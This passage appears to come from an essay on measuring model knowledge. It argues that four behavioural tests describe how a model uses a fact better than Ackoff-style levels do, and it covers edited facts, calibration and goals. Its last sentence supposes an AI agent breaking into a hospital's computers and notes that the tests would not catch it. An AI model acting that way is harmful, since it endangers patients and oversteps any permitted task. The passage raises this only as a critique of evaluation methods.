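The four tests are clearly better than the levels for explaining how a model uses a fact. The descriptions by level are not exactly wrong, but readers have to choose them by feel, and two readers could choose differently without disagreeing about the model. The descriptions by test record what the researchers did and found, and they suggest what to try next, such as letting GPT-4 write down the month before it answers. Passing one test doesn't require passing another, so a model may act on something it can't state, as AlphaZero does.

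None of the four tests requires the fact to be true, so a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin could pass them all. They suit facts better than skills, since it is unclear what stating how to ride a bicycle would mean. They also don't measure whether the model can tell a reliable answer from a guess, an ability close to the level Ackoff called understanding. One could add a calibration test to measure this.

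Wisdom is harder to replace because the fourth test doesn't assess whether goals are good. Like measurements of the belief-action gap, it measures an action against goals that the model has or that researchers attribute to it. An agent that used everything it knew to break into a hospital's computers would therefore pass.
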